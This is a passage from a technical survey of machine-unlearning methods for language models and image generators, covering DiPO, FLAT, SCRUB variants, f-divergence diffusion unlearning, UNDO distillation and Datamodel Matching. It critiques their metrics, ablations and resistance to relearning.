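| NPO with ordinary retain training | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| DiPO | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The last-epoch scores are more useful because finding the best epoch requires the retrained model. DiPO loses almost nothing by training to the end, while NPO loses more than half its forget quality.

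Qin and colleagues call 0.45 the best baseline score, but AltPO reached 0.58 with a utility of 0.56. They say that comparison uses each method's best seed, yet DiPO's scores in it exactly match its five-seed averages. The tables have other problems. For example, gradient difference has a higher forget quality at the last epoch (0.009) than at the epoch reported as its best (0.000003).

DiPO's sample answers are fluent. When asked which award a fictitious author had won, the DiPO model named a wrong award, while the NPO model repeated "nor hopefully". But Qin and colleagues also count one fact as forgotten even though the DiPO model's answer still reveals most of it. Asked about the author who typically writes in English, the model replied that her earlier books were in English and her newest ones are in Chinese.

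### What a forget quality of 0.86 means

Forget quality looks like a score out of one, but it is a p-value. For any value of the truth ratio, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of questions below it for the unlearned and the retrained model. It takes the largest difference, $D$, and converts it with a formula that *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) sets out. For $n$ questions put to each model,

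$$p\text{-value} = 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{k-1}e^{-2k^2\lambda^2}, \qquad \lambda = D\sqrt{n/2}$$

The 10% split has 400 questions. A p-value of 0.86 corresponds to $D = 0.043$, or 17 questions, and 0.45 corresponds to $D = 0.061$, or 24 questions. The usual threshold of 0.05 corresponds to about 38 questions. Qin and colleagues describe the result as "nearly doubling" the baseline, but the difference is about seven questions. On the 1% split, which has 40 questions, DiPO's 0.99 and AltPO's 0.92 are one question apart.

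If an unlearned model were equivalent to the retrained one and the test's assumptions held, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.45 is no evidence that NPO failed. The difference still favors DiPO, and the gap is larger at the last epoch. But 0.45 is an average, and it could come from five similar runs or from a mixture of near-perfect and failed ones.

All five seeds also appear to start from the same fine-tuned model. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) tested image classifiers and found that, for most methods, the result depended more on the seed of the original training than on the seed of the unlearning run. Repeating the unlearning from one model can't average out the variation from the original training. They report that the problem extends to language models,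 and that fine-tuning a small Llama on TOFU takes about ten minutes, so there is little excuse for using a single starting model.

### Results on MUSE

The news portion of MUSE doesn't score forgetting with p-values, and there DiPO's results were more mixed:

| Model | Verbatim recall | Factual recall | Retain-set knowledge | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | −99.8 |
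| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 53.8 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.3 | 28.2 | 108.1 |
| NPO with ordinary retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| DiPO | 31.7 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 98.1 |

DiPO kept nearly all the retain-set knowledge, and its verbatim recall was the closest to the retrained model's. But it closed only a third of the gap in factual recall, so the model could still give most of the facts in the articles when asked. Its utility held up better than the baselines' as the forget set grew and as deletion requests arrived one after another.

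The privacy score went from one extreme to the other, so an attacker who reverses the test can still pick out the forget set. Flattened predictions could cause this. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest that a more sophisticated pair of distributions might help.

### What the dispreferred distribution adds

The ablations replace either the forget loss or the retain loss with a standard one. These are the scores on the 10% split:

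| Forget loss | Retain loss | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPO | DiPO | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| DiPO | ordinary training | 0.00003 | 0.65 |
| NPO | DiPO | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Gradient ascent | DiPO | 0.0000000003 | 0.38 |

Qin and colleagues take this as proof that the two DiPO losses belong together. A simpler explanation is that the substitutions upset the balance between the losses. The DiPO gradient carries the factor $\beta w$, which starts at 0.025, while NPO divides its loss by $\beta$ and so starts at full strength. With equal weights, ordinary retain training could easily overpower DiPO's forget loss, and NPO could overpower DiPO's retain loss. The second and third rows fit this explanation, since one shows good utility and no forgetting and the other shows a ruined model. Tuning $\lambda$ for each combination would test this.

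A separate run used DiPO's forget loss with no retain loss, at a lower learning rate and with $\beta = 0.5$. It reached a forget quality of about 0.51 and a utility of about 0.18, whereas gradient ascent and NPO collapsed on both measures. The forget loss is therefore useful without a retain loss, but this run also used both distributions, so it doesn't separate their effects.

None of the experiments trains toward the preferred distribution alone, so they can't show what the dispreferred one contributes. The gradients suggest that it contributes little. For small $\alpha$, the two distributions lie about equally far on either side of the model's prediction, so $q^l - q^w \approx 2(p - q^w)$. Dropping the dispreferred distribution would then halve the gradient without changing its direction. In the four-token example, where $\alpha$ isn't small, the first step toward the preferred distribution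 alone is (−0.26, +0.09, +0.08, +0.08), almost parallel to DiPO's step and about two-thirds its size. For a secret that the model predicts with near certainty, amplifying the logits barely changes the distribution, so the two steps are almost the same size.

The pair of distributions would matter more if it stayed fixed, because training toward one and away from the other would then have no endpoint. That could help when the reference suppresses the secret too little, like the one above that leaves it at 54%, but a larger $\alpha$ would fix the same problem and keep the endpoint. The remaining difference is the weight $w$, which slows training as the gap widens and may explain much of DiPO's stability, but a developer could put the same weight on a loss with one reference.

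Pushing away from a target may also cause damage that the usual scores don't detect. *RA$^2$* (2026), which changes a model's internal activations instead of its output distribution, reports that stronger repulsion can look effective on direct forgetting and general utility while damaging behaviour close to the forget set. It is unknown whether DiPO does the same. Comparing a model trained on the pair of distributions with one trained on the preferred distribution alone, with the weights tuned separately for each, could test this.

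## Other f-divergences: FLAT, f-SCRUB and image generators

DiPO moves a model toward one distribution and away from another. FLAT similarly moves a model toward one written answer and away from another, and SCRUB, an older method for classifiers, moves the model away from its own original predictions. Researchers have tried several f-divergences in FLAT, SCRUB and image generators. Their results help show whether JSD's advantage over KL, which Singh and colleagues found with refusals, also holds elsewhere.

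### FLAT: two answers to one question

Wang, Wei and colleagues designed FLAT, described in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with only Forget Data* (2024; ICLR 2025), to need neither a retain set nor a second copy of the model. A retain set may be unavailable, and a second copy increases the resources needed for training. They also suspect that using either one makes it harder to separate what to forget from what to keep, because different questions often get similar answers. FLAT pairs each forget-set question with a template answer, such as "I don't know" or something irrelevant, and maximises an f-divergence between the template answer and the answer to be forgotten.

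The loss comes from the variational form of the divergence, a lower bound that holds for any function $g$. It uses the conjugate of the generator, $f^*(u) = \sup_t\,[ut - f(t)]$. This definition implies that $f(t) \ge ut - f^*(u)$ for every $t$ and $u$. Setting $t = P_i/Q_i$ and $u = g_i$, multiplying by $Q_i$ and summing gives

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) \;\ge\; \sum_i P_i\, g_i - \sum_i Q_i\, f^*(g_i)$$

The two sides are equal when $g_i = f'(P_i/Q_i)$. The right-hand side consists of two averages, so samples from $P$ and $Q$ are enough to estimate it. The usual approach is to train a separate network as $g$ to make the bound as tight as possible.

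FLAT instead uses a fixed function $g^*$ of a number $v$ that comes from the model itself. Take $v$ to be the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of an answer, with $v_e$ for the template and $v_f$ for the answer to be forgotten. Maximising the bound then means minimising

$$L = -g^*(v_e) + f^*\big(g^*(v_f)\big)$$

For KL, Wang and colleagues list $g^*(v) = v$ and $f^*(u) = e^{u-1}$, so the loss is $-v_e + e^{v_f - 1}$. The same substitution gives the other three losses. The table also shows how strongly each one raises $v_e$ and lowers $v_f$, with the model at first almost certain of the old answer ($v_e = 0.02$, $v_f = 0.98$):

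| Divergence | Loss | Pull on template at the start | Push on old answer at the start | Push once $v_f = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $-v_e + e^{v_f-1}$ | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| JSD | $\log\frac{1+e^{-v_e}}{2} + \log\frac{1+e^{v_f}}{2}$ | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Pearson (chi-squared) | $-v_e + v_f + \tfrac14 v_f^2$ | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| Total variation | $-\tfrac12\tanh v_e + \tfrac12\tanh v_f$ | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

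The function $g^*$, which Wang and colleagues call optimal, mainly keeps $g$ within the range where $f^*$ is defined. For KL, the bound is tight only if $g = 1 + \log(P/Q)$, which can be any real number, whereas an average probability lies between 0 and 1. The four losses are therefore poor estimates of the divergences they are named after, and are better understood as four ways of weighting the same two changes.

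All four losses are bounded below, unlike the one used in gradient ascent. The derivative of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, so the gradient that suppresses the old answer also shrinks as that answer's probability approaches zero. For the same reason, the gradient toward the template answer is weak at first if the model rarely starts an answer that way.

Suppose each answer is one token long and the original probabilities are (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05), with the secret first and the template fourth. The first step of the KL version changes the logits by (−0.17, +0.06, +0.03, +0.08), so the second token gains almost as much as the template. With longer answers, the old answer and the template share a context only at the first token. At later positions in the old answer, only the push away from the old answer remains, and it changes the logits by (−0.13, +0.07,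 +0.03, +0.03), the same direction as gradient ascent. FLAT thus separates the two answers but gives the model no reference for the rest of the vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues report that FLAT forgets better than existing methods on Harry Potter, MUSE and TOFU, with little loss of other abilities. In the DUET and PROD comparisons, it forgot well but badly damaged general knowledge and programming ability. Competitors ran both comparisons, so poor tuning may have contributed, but a loss with no retain term and no target for the other tokens could easily cause such damage.

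### SCRUB: moving away from the original model

Meghdad Kurmanji and colleagues introduced SCRUB in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023). The teacher is the frozen original model, and the student starts as a copy of it. Training alternates between two kinds of step, whose losses *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives in a form equivalent to

$$\text{forget set: maximise } \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,p), \qquad \text{retain set: minimise } \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,p) + \gamma\, L_{\text{label}}$$

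where $L_{\text{label}}$ is ordinary training on the correct labels. Kurmanji and colleagues added the retain steps because maximising the divergence on the forget set alone also damaged the model on the retain set.

The forget step changes logit $j$ by $\eta\,(p_j - p_j^{\text{orig}})$. This is zero at the start, when student and teacher agree, so training begins only once some small difference appears, for example from layers that behave differently during training. The difference then grows, because the step raises the logit of any class that is above its original probability. The loss doesn't require the true class to become less likely. If its probability drifts from 0.80 to 0.81, the next step raises it further, since extreme confidence is also a departure from the original. Classifiers are usually almost certain about their training images, which leaves little room to move in that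 direction, but the loss still doesn't determine which other class becomes more likely.

Forward KL is also unbounded, so training keeps pushing the student away from the original distribution. For example, if the student starts at (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) and moves nearly all the probability to the second class, reaching (0.001, 0.997, 0.001, 0.001), forward KL still pushes the first logit down with a gradient of 0.80. The JSD's gradient at that point is 0.003, so training would practically stop.

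Choosing when to stop by hand is difficult too. Georgiev, Park and colleagues point out that a perfect method would raise the loss on each forgotten example only to the loss a retrained model would have on it. That level differs between examples, and SCRUB reaches it at different times for different examples and then overshoots, so no single stopping point suits them all.

### What other divergences change

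*f-SCRUB* (Bagheri, Karimian and Aminian, 2025) replaces SCRUB's KL with other f-divergences. In *f-fum* (2026), Karimian, Bagheri and Aminian, with Kurmanji and another colleague, extended the idea to federated learning, in which the data stays on many clients' machines and a server averages their updates. *f-fum* compares KL, the JSD and chi-squared as the forget loss while keeping KL for alignment on the retain set.

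The forget loss takes the student's distribution as its first argument, so its "KL" is reverse KL, which is bounded as long as the teacher gives every class some probability. All three divergences are then largest at the same point, where the student puts all its probability on the class the teacher rated least likely. No retrained model would behave like that. The choice of divergence changes how quickly the student moves toward that point, and the retain steps have to keep it from getting there.

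Some of the experiments remove a backdoor. An attacker has added a small pixel pattern to some training images and given them a wrong label, and the forget set consists of the poisoned images or includes them. These are the accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images, in percent:

| What is removed | Before | KL | JSD | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 5 clients | 52.2 | 69.6 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| One of 10 clients | 63.6 | 71.8 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
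| 2% of the data from each of 5 clients | 58.5 | 66.6 | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| 2% of the data from each of 10 clients | 53.4 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 57.9 |

The JSD is best or almost best in every row, but clean accuracy doesn't measure forgetting. On CIFAR-100, Karimian and colleagues also measured how often the backdoor still worked, and whether KL or the JSD did better depended on the number of clients. After the removal of one client out of five, the attack succeeded 5.8% of the time with KL and 8.0% with the JSD. With ten clients, the rates were 2.2% for KL and 1.0% for the JSD.

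The results for deleting clean data from CIFAR-10 also changed with the number of clients. A membership attack should be right half the time. With five clients, it was right 63.6% of the time after KL and 49.9% after the JSD, at about the same test accuracy. With ten, KL was better on both counts, with an attack accuracy of 52.4% and a test accuracy of 73.7%, compared with 55.2% and 63.2% for the JSD. (A few entries for chi-squared are identical for two different datasets, which looks like a copying error, so small differences in these tables deserve little weight.)

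The experiment closest to the original SCRUB used a single client, so all the data was in one place. The forget set contained images with swapped labels, and the model's test error before unlearning was 4%. KL did better than the JSD in four of the five scenarios. When the forget set was an entire class, for example, the error rose to 43% with KL and 56% with the JSD. The lowest error in any scenario was 19%, so neither divergence prevented serious damage. The schedule, which Karimian and colleagues describe as extreme, had only two forget rounds and one extra recovery step.

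They conclude that no divergence is best in every setting. They also caution that a bounded loss doesn't guarantee bounded updates, because the updates also depend on the gradients, the learning rate and the number of steps.

Even a large change in a model's outputs may remove little of the information inside it. In one test in *An Illusion of Unlearning* (2026), the output accuracy of a model trained with SCRUB fell to 0%, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal features reached about 75%. However, features learned from other classes can often separate a new one, so the 75% figure means little without the same test on a retrained model.

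### Replacing one concept with another in image generators

Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, train a text-to-image diffusion model to treat an unwanted concept $c^*$ as if it were a substitute $c$. For "Van Gogh", the substitute could be "painting". The original model's prediction for the substitute is the reference:

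$$\min_p\; D_f\big(p_{\text{orig}}(x_{t-1}\,|\,x_t, c)\;\big\|\;p(x_{t-1}\,|\,x_t, c^*)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image and $x_{t-1}$ is the slightly cleaner one. This is distribution matching in the full sense, because the model learns a whole distribution for $x_{t-1}$.

Each of these distributions is a Gaussian with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, and the network predicts only its mean. For two such Gaussians with means $\mu_q$ and $\mu_p$,

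$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\lVert x-\mu_p\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_q\rVert^2\big]}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\lVert \mu_q-\mu_p\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The squared-error loss that most earlier methods use is therefore KL up to a constant. Forward and reverse KL are equal here, although the difference between them matters a lot for tokens.

Other divergences between these Gaussians also grow with the distance between the means, but at different rates. Novello and colleagues show that, up to constants, the squared Hellinger distance multiplies the gradient of the squared error $E$ by $e^{-E}$, and chi-squared multiplies it by $e^{E}$. An example with $E = 3$ therefore gets 0.05 times its usual weight under Hellinger and 20 times under chi-squared. All three losses have the same minimum, and their gradients are nearly equal close to it. Hellinger reduces the influence of large errors,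 much as the JSD does in JensUn. The formula sets the scale of $E$ in the exponent to 1, and a different scale would make the weights change faster or slower with $E$.

Most of the main results come from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The first six rows give the share of images in which CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, recognises the concept. The last two give the rate of nude images:

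| Test | Squared error (KL) | Hellinger | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase Grumpy Cat: Grumpy Cat (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.70 | – |
| Erase Grumpy Cat: Snoopy (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.97 | – |
| Erase Dalí: Dalí (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.10 | – |
| Erase Dalí: Snoopy (higher is better) | 0.67 | 1.00 | – |
| Erase Van Gogh: Van Gogh (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Erase Van Gogh: other concepts (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
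| Erase nudity: ordinary test prompts (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Erase nudity: Ring-A-Bell attack prompts (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Hellinger preserved other concepts best. Training the model less doesn't fully explain this, because in the Dalí test Hellinger erased almost as much as squared error while doing far less damage to Snoopy. Novello and colleagues overstate its advantage when they say it consistently dominates squared error, which erased Grumpy Cat more thoroughly and resisted the Ring-A-Bell attack better. When they erased ten artists' styles one after another, Hellinger removed more of Van Gogh's style but less of Monet's than squared error did.

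The paper recommends chi-squared for stronger erasure. Chi-squared erased Van Gogh slightly better, but those scores are all multiples of 0.1, so the difference may come from a single picture. It was clearly the worst of the three divergences at removing nudity.

Some divergences, such as the JSD, have no simple formula for two Gaussians. For these, Novello and colleagues use the variational form and train a second network as $g$, which competes with the generator as in a generative adversarial network. When they trained a model this way to forget Van Gogh, CLIP still recognised his style in all the images with KL, 80% with the JSD and 50% with Hellinger. When they computed KL as a squared error instead, CLIP recognised the style in 20%, so the way of computing the divergence mattered more than the choice of divergence. They attribute the rough results to small batches, which give poor estimates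 of the divergence.

Their convergence theory predicts that the variational version learns faster near the solution when $f''(1)$ is smaller. This fits Hellinger's lead over KL, since $f''(1)$ is $\tfrac12$ for Hellinger and $1$ for KL. But the JSD was not the fastest, even though its value of $\tfrac14$ is the smallest of the three.

Novello and colleagues cite earlier findings that replacing a concept with a closely related one, rather than a distant one, gives more natural images but makes it easier for later fine-tuning to bring the erased concept back.

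### Setting a minimum distance

Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, take a different approach to image generators. They look for the model closest to the original that is at least a chosen distance from the unwanted distribution $u$:

$$\min_p\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{orig}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) \ge b$$

Like SCRUB, this method moves the model away from something, but it only has to move it as far as $b$. It also reverses PDU, which limits the damage and then forgets as much as it can. Khalafi and colleagues prove that training can find the right weight $\lambda$ between the two goals automatically, although the developer still has to choose $b$.

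They consider two variants. One uses forward KL in both places, and the other replaces the minimum distance with a limit on the average of $u$ over the model's outputs. Each formulation has its own solution:

$$\text{reverse: } p \propto \left(\frac{p_{\text{orig}}}{u^{\lambda}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\lambda}}, \qquad \text{forward: } p \propto p_{\text{orig}} - \lambda u, \qquad \text{likelihood: } p \propto p_{\text{orig}}\, e^{-\lambda u}$$

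The first comes from subtracting $\lambda$ times the constraint from the objective and collecting the terms in $\log p$, which gives $\sum_i p_i\,[(1-\lambda)\log p_i - \log p_i^{\text{orig}} + \lambda\log u_i]$. For $\lambda < 1$, this is smallest at the distribution shown. The formula for that distribution divides by the unwanted distribution, much as the two-model references do when they subtract logits.

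For example, suppose there are four kinds of picture. The original model produces them with probabilities (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20), and the unwanted distribution is (0.90, 0.08, 0.01, 0.01). The second kind is harmless but slightly similar to the first. Choosing each $\lambda$ so that the first kind falls to 5% gives

- reverse KL: (0.05, 0.09, 0.43, 0.43)
- forward KL: (0.05, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33)
- likelihood: (0.05, 0.28, 0.34, 0.34)

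Reverse KL cuts the probability of the harmless neighbour by more than half, while the other two raise it. Khalafi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a mixture of three Gaussians, where reverse KL pushed the retained modes away from the erased one and the likelihood version didn't. In their experiments with a text-to-image model, the likelihood version erased the unwanted concept as well as the baselines did and preserved the retained concept better. Forward KL is more practical because it needs only samples of the unwanted data, whereas the other two need a model of it.

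### How far a ranking carries over

The best-supported pattern is that divergences that weaken the gradient on large errors protect the rest of the model when it trains toward a reference. Hellinger had this effect in image generators, and the JSD had it in JensUn. These divergences sometimes also make forgetting weaker, as with Grumpy Cat and with JensUn++ at its normal learning rate.

This ranking doesn't carry over reliably to methods that push a model away from its original predictions. JSD usually gave higher clean accuracy than KL in the federated backdoor tests, but lower when all the data was in one place. In FLAT, the name of the divergence is a poor guide to its behaviour. The JSD version pushes against a memorised answer about three-quarters as hard as the KL version, whereas the true JSD to a reference pushes about a hundred times more weakly than forward KL in that situation.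 Chi-squared is the least predictable, since it did well when Karimian and colleagues removed a whole client and badly when they removed a little data from each of ten clients.

In the framework from Khalafi and colleagues, each divergence leads to a different final distribution, so the divergences can't be ranked by speed or stability alone. A developer who chooses a divergence is also choosing what should happen to harmless concepts close to the erased one.

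## Matching a model that never saw the data

The references in the earlier sections come from held-out data, prompts or edited logits, and all are substitutes for a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. In small experiments, researchers can train that model and use it as the teacher, which rules out the reference as the cause if unlearning still falls short.

### A perfect teacher

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran this experiment twice, once with the Korean language as the forget set and once with multiplication and division. Each time they trained two small models from scratch, using a scaled-down version of Google's Gemma 2:

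| | Korean | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each model | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Training data of the original model | a billion tokens each of English and Korean | all four operations, mixed with English text |
| Training data of the retrained model | a billion tokens of English | addition and subtraction, mixed with English text |

They then trained two students to match the retrained model's output distribution using forward KL. One started from the original model and the other from random weights. Both trained on the full mixture of texts, including the forget set. In the Korean experiment, this meant a complete pass over the data, which is far more training than most unlearning methods use. Both students' divergence from the retrained model fell almost to zero.

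Next, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both students and the retrained model on the forget set for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best score an attacker could reach at each point. The student that started as the original model relearned the forgotten skill quickly, while the student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the retrained model. This happened with both forget sets and at every learning rate.

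The two students had the same teacher, loss and training text, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The retrained model is an essential control because any model would learn some Korean from the attack, which used about 8 million tokens of Korean. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of control when they tested SHRED.

Two models can produce the same outputs but retain different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a model has two weights and its output for an input $x$ is $abx$, where $b$ detects a feature and $a$ passes it on. If $a = 0$, the output is zero whatever $b$ is. If we then train the model to output 1 when $x = 1$, with squared error $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ and a small step size $\eta$, the first step raises $a$ by $\eta b$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, so the output rises by $\eta b^2$. The rise is $4\eta$ for a model that kept a strong detector, with $b = 2$, and $0.01\eta$,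 or 400 times less, for a model with a random detector of $b = 0.1$. Matching outputs can set $a$ to zero in both models without changing $b$.

Korean and arithmetic are broad skills that made up a large part of the original models' training. A fact that appeared only a few times in training may leave less behind after unlearning, but this experiment doesn't test that. It does show that a perfect reference and a near-perfect match don't guarantee removal.

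### Copying the outputs into new weights

A developer who could afford to retrain the model without the data wouldn't need unlearning. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher instead, and distilled it into a student with random weights. They called this Unlearn-and-Distill and tried it with gradient difference, RMU and training toward a uniform distribution.

Training toward the uniform target raised the teacher's loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 12.4 nats per token. A uniform prediction over Gemma's 256,000 tokens would give about 12.5, so the teacher's outputs contained almost no information about Korean. The teacher's loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The student started from random weights and could learn only from the teacher's outputs, so it learned English and very little Korean. Gu and colleagues' leakage test relies on the same reasoning.

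In both experiments, distilled students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied, and some came close to the retrained model. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 7% of the multiplication and division problems and kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction. The teacher trained toward the uniform target scored about 1% and 80%. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher balances forgetting and retention poorly.

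Training a new student costs about as much as training the original model. To reduce the cost, they developed UNDO, which stands for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

1. Unlearn the forget set with an existing method. The result is the teacher.
2. Damage a copy of the teacher by shrinking its weights and adding noise. This copy is the student.
3. Distil the teacher into the student until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set.

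The second step sets the student's weights to

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts from scratch. In the main experiments $\beta$ was 0.1, so most of the damage came from shrinking. At $\alpha = 0.6$, for example, a weight of 0.50 paired with a noise value of −0.30 becomes $0.4 \times 0.50 - 0.06 \times 0.30 = 0.18$.

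More damage made the student more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took more compute. For Korean, resistance grew roughly in proportion to the compute used, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At $\alpha = 0.6$, repairing the student took about 35% of the original training data for Korean and 20% for arithmetic. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of the retrained model using 60–80% of the compute.

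That is a modest saving in compute, but UNDO saves far more on labelling. Retraining requires someone to find everything in the training data that teaches the unwanted skill, whereas UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the data. UNDO also adds little compute for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, because the only extra step is to unlearn first.

On the Korean and arithmetic tasks, UNDO resisted relearning better than the other methods tested, including UNDIAL. Lee and colleagues also tested it on hazardous knowledge, using the WMDP benchmark and Gemma 2 2B, a model they hadn't trained themselves. There, UNDO slowed relearning, but its overall balance between forgetting and general ability was no better than that of other methods. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 55% to 49% at $\alpha = 0.25$, 37% at 0.35, and 25% at 0.6, the score expected from guessing.

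They attribute this to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google used to train the model, and they expect a developer with the full data and more compute to do better. This seems likely, but nobody has shown it at that scale.

### Whether removal needs new weights

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay by the first author of the UNDO paper, draws the stronger conclusion that no method will both use little compute and withstand a determined attacker. It argues that a network stores a skill in weights that also support many other skills, so removing one means rebuilding much of the network. The essay adds that damaging the weights is necessary but may not be sufficient, and accepts that suppressing the behaviour is enough for some threats.

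Other results make this look too pessimistic. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack usually reversed any forgetting that occurred after the loss on the retain set had risen by more than 0.1%, but earlier forgetting survived. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) builds on CIR with a technique that targets minor components of the model's internal representations. This lowered accuracy after relearning without reducing MMLU. Neither method trains a new student.

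If these results hold up, a developer may be able to remove knowledge from existing weights by changing them very precisely. But a 0.1% limit leaves little room, and removing a whole language within that limit may be much harder than removing a narrow set of facts. Running the two methods on Lee and colleagues' Korean model, with the retrained model as a control, would test both views.

### Predicting the retrained model

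Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested, in *Attribute-to-Delete*, whether a model could learn to match the outputs of one retrained without the forget set, using little compute. For small image classifiers, they fine-tuned the original model on the forget set and a sample of the retain set, minimising the squared difference between its logits and the retrained model's. The fine-tuned model came close to the retrained one on forgotten, retained and unseen images, with less than 5% of the compute needed for retraining. A retain-set sample of about 4% of the data was enough.

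Unlike SCRUB, the method rarely pushed forgotten examples past their targets, so it mattered much less when training stopped.

To avoid retraining, Georgiev and colleagues predict the retrained model's outputs with data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects a model's predictions. They train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula, called a datamodel, for each output. The coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ estimates how much training example $i$ adds to the output on input $x$. Subtracting the coefficients of the forget set $F$ from the original model's output $f(x)$ gives the target:

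$$h(x) = f(x) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x)$$

Suppose the original model gives a photo of a cat a logit of 6.0 for "cat". The photo itself contributed 1.5, and two similar photos in the forget set contributed 1.0 and 0.5. The target is then $6.0 - 3.0 = 3.0$. Subtracting only the photo's own contribution would give a target of 4.5 and leave the model too confident. Georgiev and colleagues found that leaving out the effects between examples did no harm when the forget set was random, but hurt when the forgotten images were related, as they probably would be in a real deletion request.

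The full method, Datamodel Matching, fine-tunes the original model toward these predicted outputs. This worked nearly as well as using a real retrained model as the teacher. The compute figures leave out fitting the datamodels, which required training between 1,000 and 40,000 models for CIFAR-10. Georgiev and colleagues treat this as a one-time step whose compute is spread over many deletion requests. An estimator called TRAK used a thousandth of the compute and gave worse results, but they were still better than those of earlier unlearning methods.

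They measure the remaining gap with a score called KLoM, the KL divergence of margins. A classifier's margin on an image is how far its score for the right class exceeds its scores for the others. Two retrained models give somewhat different margins because training is random, so a single pair of models isn't a fair comparison. KLoM uses 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models and computes, for each image, the divergence between the two sets of margins:

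$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{margins of retrained models} \,\|\, \text{margins of unlearned models}\big)$$

If both sets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 2 and 3, the score is 0.5. A model that guesses at random can pass a membership attack because it treats forgotten and unseen images alike, but KLoM detects that its margins are wrong.

Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile of these scores as well as the average, which makes a few badly matched images easier to notice. The largest remaining gap was on retained images. They suspect that fine-tuning reduces the original model's overfitting to these images, while a retrained model would still overfit to them.

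The method has been limited to classifiers with few classes because it has to predict every logit. For a language model with a 128,000-token vocabulary, that would mean 128,000 predictions at each position in the text. Georgiev and colleagues infer from their success that some weights close to the original ones produce nearly the same outputs as the retrained model. Given the Korean experiment, this closeness is concerning. KLoM compares only outputs, so it wouldn't show whether the forgotten data is easy to relearn.

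### What a small divergence guarantees

Two models that match on the inputs used for training or measurement may still differ on other inputs. Georgiev and colleagues give a simple example in linear regression, with 400 weights and 100 data points, 5 of which are to be forgotten. Matching the ideal model's outputs on the retained points alone made almost no progress, because the weights needed to change almost entirely in directions that don't affect the outputs on those points. Matching on the forgotten points as well solved the problem.

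For a language model, each input is a prefix, meaning all the text before the next token. A small divergence after one wording of a question doesn't guarantee a small divergence after a paraphrase, a translation or a partial answer. Peleg and colleagues saw this with partial answers when they left them out of JensUn++'s training.

Even where the measurement applies, a small divergence permits some leakage. Suppose the retrained model would never give the secret after some prefix, and the forward KL from the retrained model to the unlearned one is $d$ nats there. The unlearned model's probability for the secret, $s$, then satisfies

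$$d \ge -\log(1-s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \le 1 - e^{-d}$$

A divergence of 0.01 nats therefore allows the unlearned model to output the secret with a probability of about 1%. Someone who asks 100 times could have a 63% chance of seeing it. Divergence also adds up over tokens, so at 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 2 nats. The unlearned model could then put as much as 86% of its probability on answers the retrained model would never write.

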